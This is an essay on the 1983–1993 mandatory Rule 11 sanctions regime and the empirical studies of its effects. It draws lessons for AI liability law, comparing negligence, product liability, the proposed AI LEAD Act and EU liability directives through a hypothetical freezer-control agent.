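# Lessons for AI Liability from Mandatory Litigation Sanctions, 1983–1993

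## The 1983 sanctions rule and the basics of liability law

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what lawyers vouch for when they sign a paper in a federal civil lawsuit in the United States. From August 1983 to November 1993, it required judges to punish anyone who signed a complaint, motion or other paper without first making a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. The punishment, called a *sanction*, was usually an order to pay some of the opponent's legal fees. This version, the 1983 rule, divided judges and lawyers for as long as it was in force. Carl Tobias, a law professor, called it "the most controversial revision in the Federal Rules' half-century history". *Rule 11 Practice in Federal and State Court* (Hess, 1992) quotes him and lists at least eight empirical studies of the rule.

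Those studies make a superseded procedural rule useful to anyone interested in artificial intelligence. Lawmakers and courts are working out who should pay when an AI system causes harm. Many of the options depend on whether a company took reasonable care, and there is still little evidence on how AI companies respond to such a duty. The 1983 rule set a mandatory penalty for breaching a duty of reasonable care in litigation, and researchers collected data on what followed. Applying their findings to AI is an inference, and court filings differ from software products in many important ways.

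### Rule 11 before 1983

A civil suit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what the defendant did and what the plaintiff wants. The defendant files an answer. These documents are pleadings, and a request to the judge during the suit is a motion.

In the nineteenth century many American courts tried to keep pleadings honest by making the parties swear to them, but this worked badly. *Honesty in Pleading and Its Enforcement* (Risinger, 1976) describes how client and lawyer shifted responsibility to each other. The client could blame the legal jargon, and the lawyer could point to the client's oath. The drafters of the 1938 Federal Rules dropped the general oath and relied on the lawyer's signature instead. By signing, a lawyer certified that they had read the pleading, believed there was "good ground to support it", and were not filing it for delay. A judge could strike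 a pleading (treat it as never filed) if the lawyer had signed it to defeat the rule's purpose, and could discipline a lawyer for a "wilful" violation.

Courts read this as a test of what the lawyer actually believed. They were reluctant to punish unsupported filings and did so only on a showing of subjective bad faith, as a federal appeals court recalled in *Pantry Queen Foods Inc v. Lifschultz Fast Freight Inc*. Ignorance was therefore a fairly good defense, because a lawyer who had not checked a claim, and so knew of nothing wrong with it, could honestly sign the filing.

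The rule was almost never used. Risinger searched the reported cases from 1938 to 1976 and found 19 in which one side had made a genuine Rule 11 motion against the other, the first of them in 1950. Courts found violations in nine of the 19, and in two more cases where judges had raised the issue themselves. Lawyers were penalized in three of those eleven cases. In one, they had to pay the expenses they had caused. In another, the judge disbarred the lawyer, but an appeals court reversed the order because the procedure had been unfair. In the third, the court put the lawyer's name in an index in case he got into trouble again, though Risinger doubted that this sanction was effective.

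*Local Legal Culture and the Control of Litigation* (Kritzer and Zemans, 1993) gives the usual summary of 3 sanctions in 19 cases with motions. This is slightly off, because the judge raised the issue in the disbarment case without a motion, so that case is not among the 19. The error hardly matters, since a lawyer of the 1960s had little reason to think about Rule 11, even allowing for sanctions that never reached a published opinion.

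Baum (1991), in *The Seven Year Itch*, gives some reasons for the neglect. Judges were unsure what conduct triggered the rule and found bad faith hard to establish. The main remedy, striking a pleading, also hurt the client for the lawyer's conduct.

### What the 1983 text required

The new text took effect on August 1, 1983, according to the law review note *Reasonable Inquiry Under Rule 11*. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court went through the text sentence by sentence and held that clients who sign court papers must meet the same kind of standard as their lawyers.

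The rule's opening sentences required a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign every pleading, motion and other paper. The old rule had referred only to pleadings.

The next part of the rule, which the Court called its heart, made the signature a certificate. The signer certified having read the paper and holding a belief, "formed after reasonable inquiry", that it was well grounded in fact and supported by either existing law or a good-faith argument for changing the law. Allowing good-faith arguments for change protected lawyers who wanted a court to overrule a precedent. The signer also certified that the paper served no improper purpose, such as harassing the opponent, causing needless delay or driving up costs.

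The requirement of "reasonable inquiry" replaced a subjective standard, based on what the lawyer believed, with an objective one, based on what a reasonable lawyer in the same position would have done before signing. An honest but careless lawyer fails the objective standard. In *Thomas v. Capital Security Services Inc* (1988), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, said that good faith no longer protected anyone. The court also said that only conduct at the time of signing counts, comparing its review to a snapshot, and it rejected earlier rulings that had made lawyers keep re-examining a paper already filed. In its official notes, the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules, which had drafted the amendment, likewise told judges to avoid "the wisdom of hindsight".

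If someone signed a paper in violation of the rule, the court "shall impose" an appropriate sanction on the signer, the client or both, either on the opponent's motion or on its own initiative. The main change from the past was the word "shall", which made sanctions mandatory. In *Thomas*, employees had sued a security company for race and sex discrimination and lost. The trial judge thought their broad complaint seemed to show a lack of inquiry but declined to sanction anyone, partly because the law on how broad such a complaint could be was unsettled. A panel of appeals judges sent the question back, reasoning that if the trial judge had found a violation, the judge had to impose a sanction.

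Judges could still choose the kind and size of the sanction. The rule's text named one option, payment of the reasonable expenses that the filing had caused the opponent, "including a reasonable attorney's fee". This was a significant step in the United States, where litigants normally pay their own lawyers, win or lose. In other countries, the loser often pays the winner's lawyers. The U.S. Supreme Court insisted that Rule 11 did not change the American principle, because a sanction depended on whether a particular paper was well founded and covered only the cost of that paper. In practice, though, paying the opponent became the standard penalty. The Federal Judicial Center's *Rule 11* (1991), a study by the research arm of the federal courts, covers 379 sanction orders in opinions published from 1984 to 1989. In 87% of them the judge awarded fees to the other side, and the median award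 was $3,735.

### One complaint, from filing to sanction

Suppose a packing machine crushes a worker's hand. The worker tells a lawyer that a company named Northfield built the machine, and the lawyer signs and files a complaint against Northfield. Nobody has looked at the nameplate, which carries another manufacturer's name. Northfield's lawyers spend 30 hours at $150 an hour showing that Northfield didn't build the machine and asking the judge to dismiss the case. They also file a motion for $4,500 in sanctions.

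Under the 1938 text the motion would very likely fail, since the worker's lawyer sincerely believed the claim. Under the 1983 rule the judge asks what a reasonable lawyer would have done before signing. If the factory had refused to let the lawyer in and the deadline for suing was the next morning, relying on the client may have been reasonable. If the lawyer had three months and a client who still worked beside the machine, it probably wasn't. If the judge finds it unreasonable, the judge must impose a sanction, though it might be the full $4,500, a smaller sum or a reprimand. Withdrawing the complaint a week after filing would not undo the violation, which occurred when the lawyer signed. (The 1993 amendment changed this by giving filers 21 days to withdraw.) Baum cites a similar 1984 case in Illinois in which a court imposed sanctions for naming the wrong defendant after too little investigation.

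*Business Guides* itself arose from an honest mistake. Business Guides published trade directories and planted small errors in them, which it called seeds, to catch copyists. In 1986 it asked a court for an emergency order against a competitor, Chromatic, claiming to have found ten of its seeds in Chromatic's directory. The judge's law clerk spent an hour telephoning the listed businesses and learned that nine of the ten listings were correct. Business Guides had compiled its list of seeds after publication, by comparing its directory with questionnaires that the listed businesses had filled in. Where the two differed, an employee assumed that the questionnaire was right, but often it contained a slip that proofreaders had fixed in the directory.

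The magistrate who investigated accepted this explanation but still recommended sanctions. He excused the company's law firm for the first filing, because it had believed the matter urgent and had relied on a sophisticated client, but not for failing to investigate once errors began to surface. The judge dismissed the suit and ordered Business Guides to pay $13,865.66, the amount of Chromatic's legal expenses and costs. The rule's defenders can easily justify this sanction, since an hour of phone calls would have avoided it, but many other cases were closer.

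### What the drafters wanted

In notes quoted in *Rule 11 in the Constitutional Case*, the committee hoped that sanctions would discourage delay and abuse and streamline litigation "by lessening frivolous claims or defenses". Compensating opponents was a secondary aim. Levin and Sobel (1987) point out in *Achieving Balance in the Developing Law of Sanctions* that the committee put the word "Sanctions" into the rule's title to stress deterrence, and that it openly aimed in its notes to make judges less reluctant to punish. The committee also wrote that it did not intend to chill lawyers' "enthusiasm or creativity", so it saw the danger of deterring too much and trusted judges to avoid it.

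After nearly four years, Levin, then director of the Federal Judicial Center, and Sobel thought this trust was justified. They judged the rule favorably overall and found that appeals courts had mostly restrained trial judges who went too far. They also expected it to achieve only modest results. Federal courts received about 250,000 civil cases a year, so if fear of sanctions deterred 2,500 plaintiffs, filings would fall by 1%.

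Nobody knew how many of those cases were frivolous. As Kritzer and Zemans remark, the rulemakers asserted a problem without first checking whether frivolous filings were common. In a later survey in the Federal Judicial Center report, about three quarters of federal trial judges described groundless litigation on their dockets as a small problem or none. But by then the 1983 rule had been in force for years, and around 40% of the judges said that the problem had eased in that time. The survey therefore can't show whether the problem was small because the rule worked or because groundless litigation had never been common.

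### Who pays when an AI system causes a loss

Liability law covers harm outside the courtroom. Suppose a cold-storage company lets an AI agent run its freezers. The agent is a program that reads the sensors, decides on temperatures and changes the settings without asking anyone. A software company designed and trained it. One night the agent turns the cooling down to save electricity, and $40,000 worth of fish spoils. The fish belongs to a fishmonger who rents space there. The software company is the *developer*, meaning whoever designs, trains or substantially modifies an AI system. The storage company is the *deployer*, meaning whoever puts the system to use or offers it to others. Contracts aside, the fishmonger could sue either company or both.

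One route is *negligence*, the main form of fault-based liability. The fishmonger must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable company would have done, and thereby caused the loss. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, put the test of reasonable care as an inequality. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident without it, and L the size of the loss. Say that an independent temperature alarm costs the storage company $600 a year and would prevent this kind of accident. If the yearly chance of a spoiled shipment is 2%, the expected loss is 0.02 × $40,000 = $800, and going without the alarm was careless. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is $400, and the company acted reasonably. Few people could say in advance which figure is right for a new AI agent, and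 the verdict depends on it. The developer's case has the same structure, with further testing in place of the alarm.

Under *strict liability*, it doesn't matter how careful the defendant was. The fishmonger would have to show only that the agent caused the loss and that the law places this kind of risk on the defendant, as American law does for blasting with explosives. The developer would then have to pay whether it had tested the agent for a year or an afternoon.

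Product liability lies between negligence and strict liability. The seller of a product is liable for harm from a *defect*, which can arise in manufacture, in design or in the warnings. If the storage company received a corrupted copy of the software, that would resemble a manufacturing defect, and the seller could not defend itself by showing that it had taken care. The design might be defective if it set no fixed limit on how warm the agent could make a freezer. The warnings might be defective if they did not mention that the agent tends to treat a dead sensor as a cold one. For design and warnings, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative existed, which repeats much of the negligence inquiry. Courts and legislators also disagree about when software counts as a product.

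Every route to liability requires *causation*. The basic test is whether the loss would have happened without the error. If a power cut would have spoiled the fish that same night, the agent's error made no difference. The law also excludes harms too remote from the conduct. The developer might argue that the real cause was the storage company's decision to run without an alarm.

The *burden of proof* determines which side loses when the evidence doesn't settle an issue. In an American civil case, the plaintiff normally has this burden and must show that each element of the claim is more likely true than not. This could be hard for the fishmonger, because the two companies hold the records of what the agent did, and even they may be unable to explain why it did so.

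Under both negligence law and the 1983 rule, the central question is whether a person acted reasonably, given what they could have known at the time. A judge or jury decides this afterwards, usually knowing how things turned out, and a person found careless has to pay. The two differ in that a sanction required no injury, for example, and was usually far smaller than a damages award. Strict liability has less in common with the rule, because the uncertainty is about causation and the scope of the duty to pay rather than about care. But a developer about to release an agent under a negligence regime is in a similar position to a lawyer about to sign a complaint in 1985, knowing that a finding of carelessness will cost money but unsure what a court will call careless.

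## How researchers measured the rule's effects

Researchers who studied the 1983 rule looked for its effects in different places, which explains much of their disagreement. A lawyer worried about sanctions might spend longer checking a claim, drop it, or turn the client away. The opposing lawyer might threaten a sanctions motion in a letter and never file it. If a motion did reach a judge, the judge might grant it, deny it, or leave it undecided until the case settled. Court files record the motions and rulings but little of the rest, and published law reports include only a fraction of the rulings.

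### Ten cases on paper

The earliest of the main studies, Kassin's *An Empirical Study of Rule 11 Sanctions* (1985), used written case summaries rather than real decisions. Each of 292 federal trial judges read one of ten summaries, which were adapted from published opinions. Every summary ended with one side asking the court to decide the case without a trial and to sanction the opponent. The judges then said whether the filing broke the rule, whether the lawyer had broken it willfully, whether they would award fees, and how they thought other judges would rule.

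Around thirty judges in this study read the same facts, so the many differences in their answers had to come from the judges themselves. In a real courthouse, by contrast, a judge who imposes many sanctions may simply receive worse filings. The answers seem to have had some connection to how the judges behaved in real cases, since those who reported imposing sanctions often in their own courts were also tougher on the hypothetical lawyers.

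Overall, 48% of the judges would have awarded expenses. All ten summaries came from disputes that had already produced a sanctions motion and a published opinion, so this figure doesn't estimate how often judges punished lawyers in practice. Kassin studied only judges, so his results can't show whether lawyers had become more careful.

### Published opinions

Several researchers relied on published opinions, which anyone with access to a legal database can search. According to Hess, Georgene Vairo's *Rule 11: A Critical Analysis* (1988) used reported decisions as its data. For *The Rule 11 Sanctioning Process* (1988), Willging sampled 25% of the opinions from August 1983 to April 1987 that mainly concerned the rule, and also conducted interviews.

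Researchers at the Federal Judicial Center tried to collect every published opinion on Rule 11 from 1984 through 1989. They first searched by the subject codes that a legal publisher assigns to opinions, but this missed many rulings in which sanctions were a side issue. A text search added 1,188 trial-court opinions to the 543 they already had. Law students then read all 1,731 and found that only 835 involved a request for sanctions or a judge's own proposal to impose them. The others mentioned Rule 11 in passing or as an analogy.

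Even a complete set of published opinions is a poor guide to what courts do, because judges, courts and publishers choose which opinions to print. The Federal Judicial Center's *Special issue on Rule 11* (1991) compares published opinions with case files in five federal districts. Those districts produced 66 published opinions on Rule 11 issues from 1983 through 1989. Their case files covered a shorter period but contained 980 cases with Rule 11 activity and 769 rulings. Judges wrote 456 opinions in making those rulings, and most of those opinions were never published. Publication was also uneven across the country. Ten districts produced 59% of the published trial-court opinions, and the two that include Manhattan and Chicago produced 38%.

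The choice of source changes the results considerably, as these figures from the Federal Judicial Center show:

| Measure | Published opinions, 1984–1989 | Files in five districts, 1987–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Imposition rate (share of rulings that imposed a sanction) | 43% | 20% to 31% |
| Imposition rate in civil rights cases | 56% | 25% to 41% |
| Average award to the opponent | $22,838 | $2,091 to $6,197 |
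| Largest award to the opponent | $954,800 | $50,000 |
| Requests that received a hearing | 10% | 10% to 48% |

Together, the files from the five districts contain 205 sanctions in 769 rulings, a rate of 27%. The rate in published opinions alone is more than one and a half times as high. In most of the districts, the files do not show that judges were especially hard on civil rights cases, as the published opinions suggest. A few enormous awards inflate the published average, but the published median falls within the range of the medians in the files, $1,000 to $3,776.

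Willging suggests that the gap arose partly because many of the early opinions seem to have been published to set standards for the new rule or to warn other lawyers, which an opinion that punishes someone does better than a routine denial. He thought this selection also made expensive side disputes over sanctions look unavoidable under the rule. Geography may explain some of the gap too, since the file study didn't include Manhattan or Chicago, where judges may actually have been stricter. The figures can't separate these explanations.

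### Case files

In 1990 the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules was reviewing the 1983 version of Rule 11 after years of complaints and asked the Federal Judicial Center for evidence. The Center's team surveyed judges, read the published opinions and examined case files in Arizona, the District of Columbia, northern Georgia, eastern Michigan and western Texas. They picked these districts mainly because the clerks kept computerized dockets, the running lists of everything filed in a case. The team searched 55,328 cases electronically and found 980 with Rule 11 activity, either a party's motion or a judge's own order. They then read the paper files, which included requests that judges had denied or never answered.

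Dividing 980 by 55,328 gives 1.8%, but this is too low, because many of the cases were still open and might yet draw a motion. The researchers corrected for this with a life table, a method that demographers use to estimate lifespans when many of the people studied are still alive. In its standard form, the calculation is

P = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T)

where h₁ is the share of cases that draw their first Rule 11 motion in the first month, h₂ the share of the remaining cases that draw one in the second month, and so on up to T, the age of the oldest case. A case filed six months before the search helps to estimate the first six terms and has no influence on the later ones. In western Texas, 2.5% of the cases had Rule 11 activity by the time of the search, and the life table put the eventual figure at 3.1% within 39 months. The estimates for the other districts ran from 2.0% to 2.4%,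 though the one for eastern Michigan covers only 22 months.

Comparisons between studies also depend on whether the sanction rate is a share of requests or of rulings. Parties and judges in the five districts raised Rule 11 in 1,264 motions and orders, excluding requests to reconsider earlier rulings. Judges never ruled on 342 of them, because the case ended or the underlying issue went away, and another 152 were still pending. The 205 sanctions are therefore 27% of the rulings but only 16% of the requests. Hess divides by requests when he reports that the federal court in Spokane, Washington, imposed sanctions in 17% of instances, which makes the court look unusually lenient. It imposed sanctions in 19 of the 91 requests it decided, or 21%, which is within the range of the five districts.

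The Federal Judicial Center cautioned that its five districts might not be typical, because each included at least one big metropolitan area. Recent cases also overrepresent motions that come early in a lawsuit. The team could not measure the monetary cost of sanctions disputes, so it counted pleadings, hearings and pages instead. On the sensitive question of whether judges were punishing reasonable civil rights arguments, the team relied on the judgment of one researcher, Willging, who read every civil rights file with a sanction. The team published his case summaries and invited readers to disagree.

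Hess studied the federal court in one city from August 1983 to the end of 1990. The court's 6,841 civil cases in that period included 110 formal requests for sanctions. Requests rose from 4 in 1984 to 16 in 1985, fell to 11 or 12 a year in 1987 and 1988, then rose to 22 in 1989 and 31 in 1990. The decline through 1988 fit some commentators' prediction that activity would fade once lawyers got used to the rule, but the later increase did not. The court granted 13% of requests from 1984 through 1989 and 29% in 1990. These numbers are small, however, and the 1990 rate is based on nine sanctions in a court with three trial judges.

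Hess also studied the state court in the same city, which had had a nearly identical rule since 1985. The court's docket entries were too terse to search, so Hess had to open the file of every civil case with any motion in 1990, and found 48 requests for sanctions.

*Rule 11 in Transition* (1989) is the report of a task force that studied the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. According to Hess, it covers every Rule 11 question that trial judges there decided between July 1987 and June 1988, and includes surveys of judges and lawyers. Including every decision avoids the bias of studying only published ones. But the report leaves out requests that judges never decided, which were 27% of the total in the Federal Judicial Center's five districts. It also covers only one year of decisions, and the Spokane figures show how unrepresentative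 a single year can be. The task force's first recommendation was more empirical research.

### What lawyers and judges reported

Court files don't record the cases that lawyers turn away, so they can't show how many claims the rule kept out of court or whether those claims had merit. If filings fall after a new penalty is introduced, the missing cases may be the frivolous ones the drafters wanted to prevent or sound ones that lawyers were afraid to file. Asking lawyers is the only practical way to find out.

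The American Judicature Society, a nonprofit organization concerned with the courts, ran a large survey of lawyers in the spring of 1991. According to Kritzer and Zemans, who worked on the survey, the team sampled cases from eleven federal districts and identified the lead lawyers on both sides, excluding those for the federal government. The districts ranged from Los Angeles and Chicago to Montana and northern Mississippi. Arizona was the only one also covered by the Federal Judicial Center's file study. The team sent 4,496 lawyers a twelve-page questionnaire, up to three times, with a letter from the chief judge of the regional appeals court. Almost 75% of them (3,358) replied, an excellent response rate for such a long questionnaire.

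The questions covered the previous twelve months and six kinds of experience:

- a case in which the court imposed a sanction
- a formal request that did not lead to a sanction
- a mention of Rule 11 in court or in court papers, without a formal request
- a mention by one side to the other outside court
- a case in which nobody on the other side raised the rule but the lawyer took it into account anyway
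- a case that the lawyer declined out of concern about sanctions

The last three would be missing from almost any court file. If the rule worked mainly through caution and private threats, a survey like this could detect effects that a docket search would miss.

The answers depend on memory and on lawyers' understanding of their own motives. A lawyer who turned down a weak case for several reasons may blame Rule 11, or may forget that it played a part. Everyone in the sample had recently been lead counsel in a federal case, so it would miss lawyers who had given up federal work because of the rule. For comparisons between districts, Kritzer and Zemans excluded lawyers who practiced in several districts or mainly outside the eleven studied, which left 2,421 lawyers.

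The Federal Judicial Center sent a questionnaire to all 751 federal trial judges in November 1990. Of these, 583 responded and 564 completed it. The questionnaire covered only cases with lawyers on both sides and asked for estimates, without any check of court records. Judges could answer "can't say", and on some subjects many did. Nearly a fifth gave no view on whether groundless litigation had changed since 1983. Many of them had become judges after 1983, so they had no earlier experience on the bench to compare with.

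Judges and lawyers often disagreed about the rule's effects in the same court. In Hess's survey, every judge said that the rule had no effect on relations between lawyers and their clients, while 35% of the lawyers who worked mainly in federal court said that it had made them worse. Judges were also much more likely to think that the rule had reduced filings meant to delay or harass. They disagreed partly because judges don't hear lawyers tell clients that a client's word is no longer enough, and lawyers see few cases besides their own. Hess also asked judges about the lawyers who appeared before them but asked lawyers partly about themselves, and few people will say that they used to file papers for delay. Most lawyers saw no change in their opponents either, however. The survey included six federal judges and 41 lawyers who practiced mainly in federal court.

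Self-interest probably matters as well, since judges impose sanctions and lawyers pay them. Willging interviewed 36 judges and 60 lawyers, many of them about particular cases that had ended in sanctions. More than 80% of the judges in districts with many sanctions thought the rule did more good than harm, compared with half of the lawyers who had been sanctioned. Half is still surprisingly high for that group, although the figure comes from only 14 people.

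### No courts for comparison

None of these studies can establish how much of what it found was due to the 1983 rule. The new text took effect in every federal court on the same day, so none remained under the old rule for comparison. There was also no earlier count of frivolous filings to use as a baseline. Other things changed during the decade, including the mix of cases and the way judges managed them. In Spokane, 71% of federal practitioners said the rule made them investigate facts more thoroughly. This is decent evidence of an effect, but it doesn't show how much they would have investigated in 1990 without the rule.

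By Hess's count, 34 states had substantially adopted the 1983 text by the early 1990s, and 16 still had rules modeled on the earlier text. With figures from before and after each adoption, researchers could have compared states that switched with states that did not. None of the earlier studies Hess reviewed covered state courts, and his own covered one county in a state that had switched. Hess quotes the law professor Maurice Rosenberg, who wrote in 1988 that "no study has yet gotten to the bottom of the issue". The larger studies of 1991 described the rule's operation far better but had the same difficulty establishing cause and effect. Surveys in 1995 and 2005 came after the text had changed again.

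### Counting AI lawsuits and incidents

Anyone measuring the effect of an AI liability law will run into problems similar to those in the sanctions studies. A count of published judgments will miss claims that settle, go to private arbitration or get dismissed in a sentence, and it will probably include too many large or novel cases. Lists of AI incidents compiled from news reports have a comparable bias, because they include only injuries that a journalist heard about and found interesting. Keyword searches will pick up a lot of irrelevant material, such as disputes over a lawyer's use of a chatbot to write a brief.

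Court files would be a better source if researchers could find the relevant ones. Plaintiffs in federal court already submit a cover sheet with a code for the type of case, and the Federal Judicial Center used those codes to sort its files. A code for harm involving an AI system would let researchers follow all such claims from filing to outcome, including those that end without attracting attention.

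Researchers also need to start collecting data before the law takes effect. Useful data would include complaints, insurance claims, developers' pre-release testing, and the products they delay or abandon, with the reasons. An abandoned product is the closest equivalent to a case that a lawyer turned away, and outsiders will rarely learn of it unless someone asks. Once a law is in force, developers who dislike it have a motive to blame it for every cancellation, so earlier records are more reliable. If only some states adopt liability rules, researchers could make the comparison that was missing in 1983, provided someone collects the same data in both groups from the start.

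## Liability rules proposed and enacted for AI

The European Union's new product liability rules cover products marketed after 9 December 2026, which leaves little time to collect data before they take effect. The United States has no comparable federal law, though a Senate bill would create one. Several states have laws that fine developers for breaking safety and reporting rules. American judges are also applying ordinary tort law, the law of civil wrongs, to chatbots.

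The table compares the main texts. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) is pending. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) is usually called the Product Liability Directive. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and later withdrew it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose fines but don't provide damages to injured people.

| | AI LEAD Act | EU Product Liability Directive | EU AI Liability Directive | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
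|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Developer, sometimes the deployer | Manufacturer, including a software developer; sometimes an importer or seller | Anyone at fault under national law | Large developers of the most advanced models |
| Trigger | Careless design or warnings, a broken promise, or a dangerous defect | A defect, whatever care the manufacturer took | Fault | Breach of a safety or reporting duty, with or without injury |
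| Proof | Claimant proves each element; court may infer a defect | Claimant proves defect, damage and causation, with the help of presumptions | Claimant proves fault and damage; court may presume part of causation | State proves the breach |
| Payment | Damages and legal fees to claimants; civil penalties in federal government suits | Full compensation to injured individuals | Damages under national law | Capped fines to the state |
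| Court's discretion | Whether to infer a defect; size of damages | Whether a claim is plausible and proof too difficult | Whether proof is too difficult, for most AI systems | Size of the fine, up to the cap |
| Status in December 2026 | Pending | Applies to products marketed after 9 December | Withdrawn in 2025 | SB 53 in force; RAISE Act from January 2027 |

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025. It would let people sue AI developers in federal court on four grounds, with the usual civil burden of proof. The Senate Judiciary Committee points out in its summary that the bill doesn't prescribe particular steps in developing a system. Developers would therefore have to work out for themselves what care requires.

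In the example of the freezer agent that spoiled $40,000 worth of fish, a fishmonger suing on the first ground, careless design, would have to prove negligence and show that a reasonable alternative design, such as a fixed temperature limit, would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A claimant has to show an alternative unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable".

The U.S. Senate bill defines design unusually broadly. The definition covers the choice of training data, testing, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), and "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear" in the product. The developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that nobody had designed the agent to mistake a dead sensor for a cold one, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the risk.

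When a claimant can't identify a specific defect, the bill lets the court infer one if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes don't wholly explain it. American courts have long allowed similar inferences about exploding bottles and failed brakes. It may be harder to say what ordinarily causes an AI agent's accidents, because few agents have a long accident record.

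The second ground is failure to warn. The claimant must prove that the developer knew of the risk when the product left its control, or should have foreseen it given the science of the time. Developers need not warn about open and obvious risks, but the bill presumes that a risk is not obvious to anyone under 18. The third ground is breach of an express warranty, which does not require proof of carelessness. If the developer had promised in its brochure that the agent would never let a freezer rise above −15°C, the fishmonger would need to show only that the agent let one do so and that the fish spoiled as a result.

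The fourth ground is strict liability for a product that was "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when sold. The developer is liable even if it "exercised all possible care". But the bill doesn't define a defective condition for this purpose, and its requirement to prove an alternative design appears under the first ground. Claimants' lawyers would presumably plead the fourth ground whenever they could, to avoid that requirement. If judges required an alternative design anyway, the strict claim would be close to the negligence claim. How strict the law would be in practice therefore probably depends on whether judges require one.

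The bill treats deployers much more leniently. The storage company would be liable as a developer only if it had substantially modified the agent or intentionally misused it. Otherwise the court must dismiss the company from the suit on request, if the developer is before the court and able to pay. If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the storage company can be liable in its place and may try to recover the money from the developer. These rules don't cover the company's decision to do without a $600 temperature alarm. The fishmonger would have to pursue that as ordinary negligence under state law, which the bill displaces only where the two conflict.

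A fishmonger who trades through a company might also be unable to sue under the bill. Its section headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but the clause on who may sue lists only the federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals.

Harm under the bill includes physical damage, financial and reputational injury, and emotional distress. The bill does not cap damages. Claimants can recover reasonable legal fees, but the bill has no matching provision for developers who win. Developers and deployers could not use their terms and conditions to waive these rights or rule out a forum, a restriction that seems aimed at clauses that force users into private arbitration. Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. The law would also apply to harm that occurred before its enactment, if the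 suit was filed afterwards. This would compensate some earlier victims but could not deter the conduct that harmed them.

In late August 2026, PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as introduced. Bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The new directive replaces one from 1985, before most products contained software. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes inside a device or runs on the developer's servers. American courts have not settled that question. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is still liable for defects in that product.

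The directive would not help the fishmonger, because it compensates only natural persons and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. Suppose instead that a family buys a home freezer with a similar agent built in. The food thaws and refreezes while they are away, and a child who eats it becomes seriously ill. The directive covers personal injury such as the child's illness, including medically recognized psychological harm, as well as damage to private property and the loss of private data.

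The family must prove that the freezer was defective, that the child suffered harm and that the defect caused the harm. How careful the manufacturer was doesn't matter. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts also consider how the product might change as it learns after sale.

The family can first ask the manufacturer for evidence. The manufacturer must disclose the relevant evidence it holds once the family has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, perhaps a doctor's report and a temperature history from the freezer's app. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protects trade secrets. American litigants already have broad rights to each other's documents, but this is a significant change in much of Europe.

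Several presumptions then shift the burden of proof. The court presumes a defect if

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence,
- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

Once the family has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect. A further presumption, for complex cases, is the most important for AI. If the family still faces "excessive difficulties" in proving its case after disclosure, for instance because of technical complexity, it need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

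These provisions will help claimants more in some countries than in others. Judges have to decide what counts as plausible, excessively difficult or sufficiently likely. German courts normally expect a claimant to convince the judge fully, so a standard of likelihood would ease the burden considerably. It may change less in Ireland, where civil claimants already need only show that their case is more probable than not.

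A manufacturer's main defense is that nobody could have discovered the defect given the most advanced scientific knowledge available, although member states may remove this defense. It brings back a little of the negligence inquiry, but with a standard well above that of a reasonable company. A developer can't rely on it merely because its own staff missed a flaw that published research had described.

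Under the European rules, manufacturers can normally also argue that the defect arose after sale, but not if it was caused by a software update under their control or by the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Most of the AI LEAD Act's tests, by contrast, apply at the time of sale or distribution. The European approach suits online AI services better, because a developer may change the model many times after a customer signs up.

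The directive sets no cap on compensation and does not provide for punitive damages. When several companies are responsible for the same harm, each is liable for all of it, and none can contract out of liability to the injured person. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control counts as its manufacturer. Importers can also be liable when the manufacturer is outside the EU, and distributors can be liable if they fail to identify a responsible company within the EU. A deployer that simply uses the product faces claims only under other national laws.

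A directive requires governments to change their laws, and injured people then sue under those national laws. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for national legislation. In a country that misses the deadline, the family could not rely on the directive itself against a private manufacturer. Judges there would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allowed, and the family might have a claim against the state for the delay.

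According to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, the earlier rules will continue to govern products marketed up to the same date, and the new rules will govern later ones. European courts will therefore hear claims about similar products under both sets of rules for several years, which will let researchers make one of the comparisons that were impossible for the 1983 rule. The division will be less clear for software that changes constantly, because a substantially modified product can count as new.

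### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive would have dealt with cases like the fishmonger's. It would have covered businesses as well as individuals, and any loss that national law compensates, but only where someone was at fault. It would have kept each country's definition of fault and made two parts of the case easier to prove.

The first part dealt with evidence. A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose records about it, and presumed a breach of the relevant duty of care if they refused. High-risk systems are the category for which the EU's AI Act sets its most detailed safety duties. The second part dealt with the causal link between a person's fault and what the AI system did. Even if the fishmonger shows that the developer neglected a legal duty to test the agent that was meant to prevent this kind of damage, it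 may be impossible to prove that the missing tests explain why the agent turned down the cooling that night. The court would have presumed this link if it was reasonably likely and if the agent's action had led to the loss. For other systems, the presumption would have applied only where the judge found the link excessively difficult to prove.

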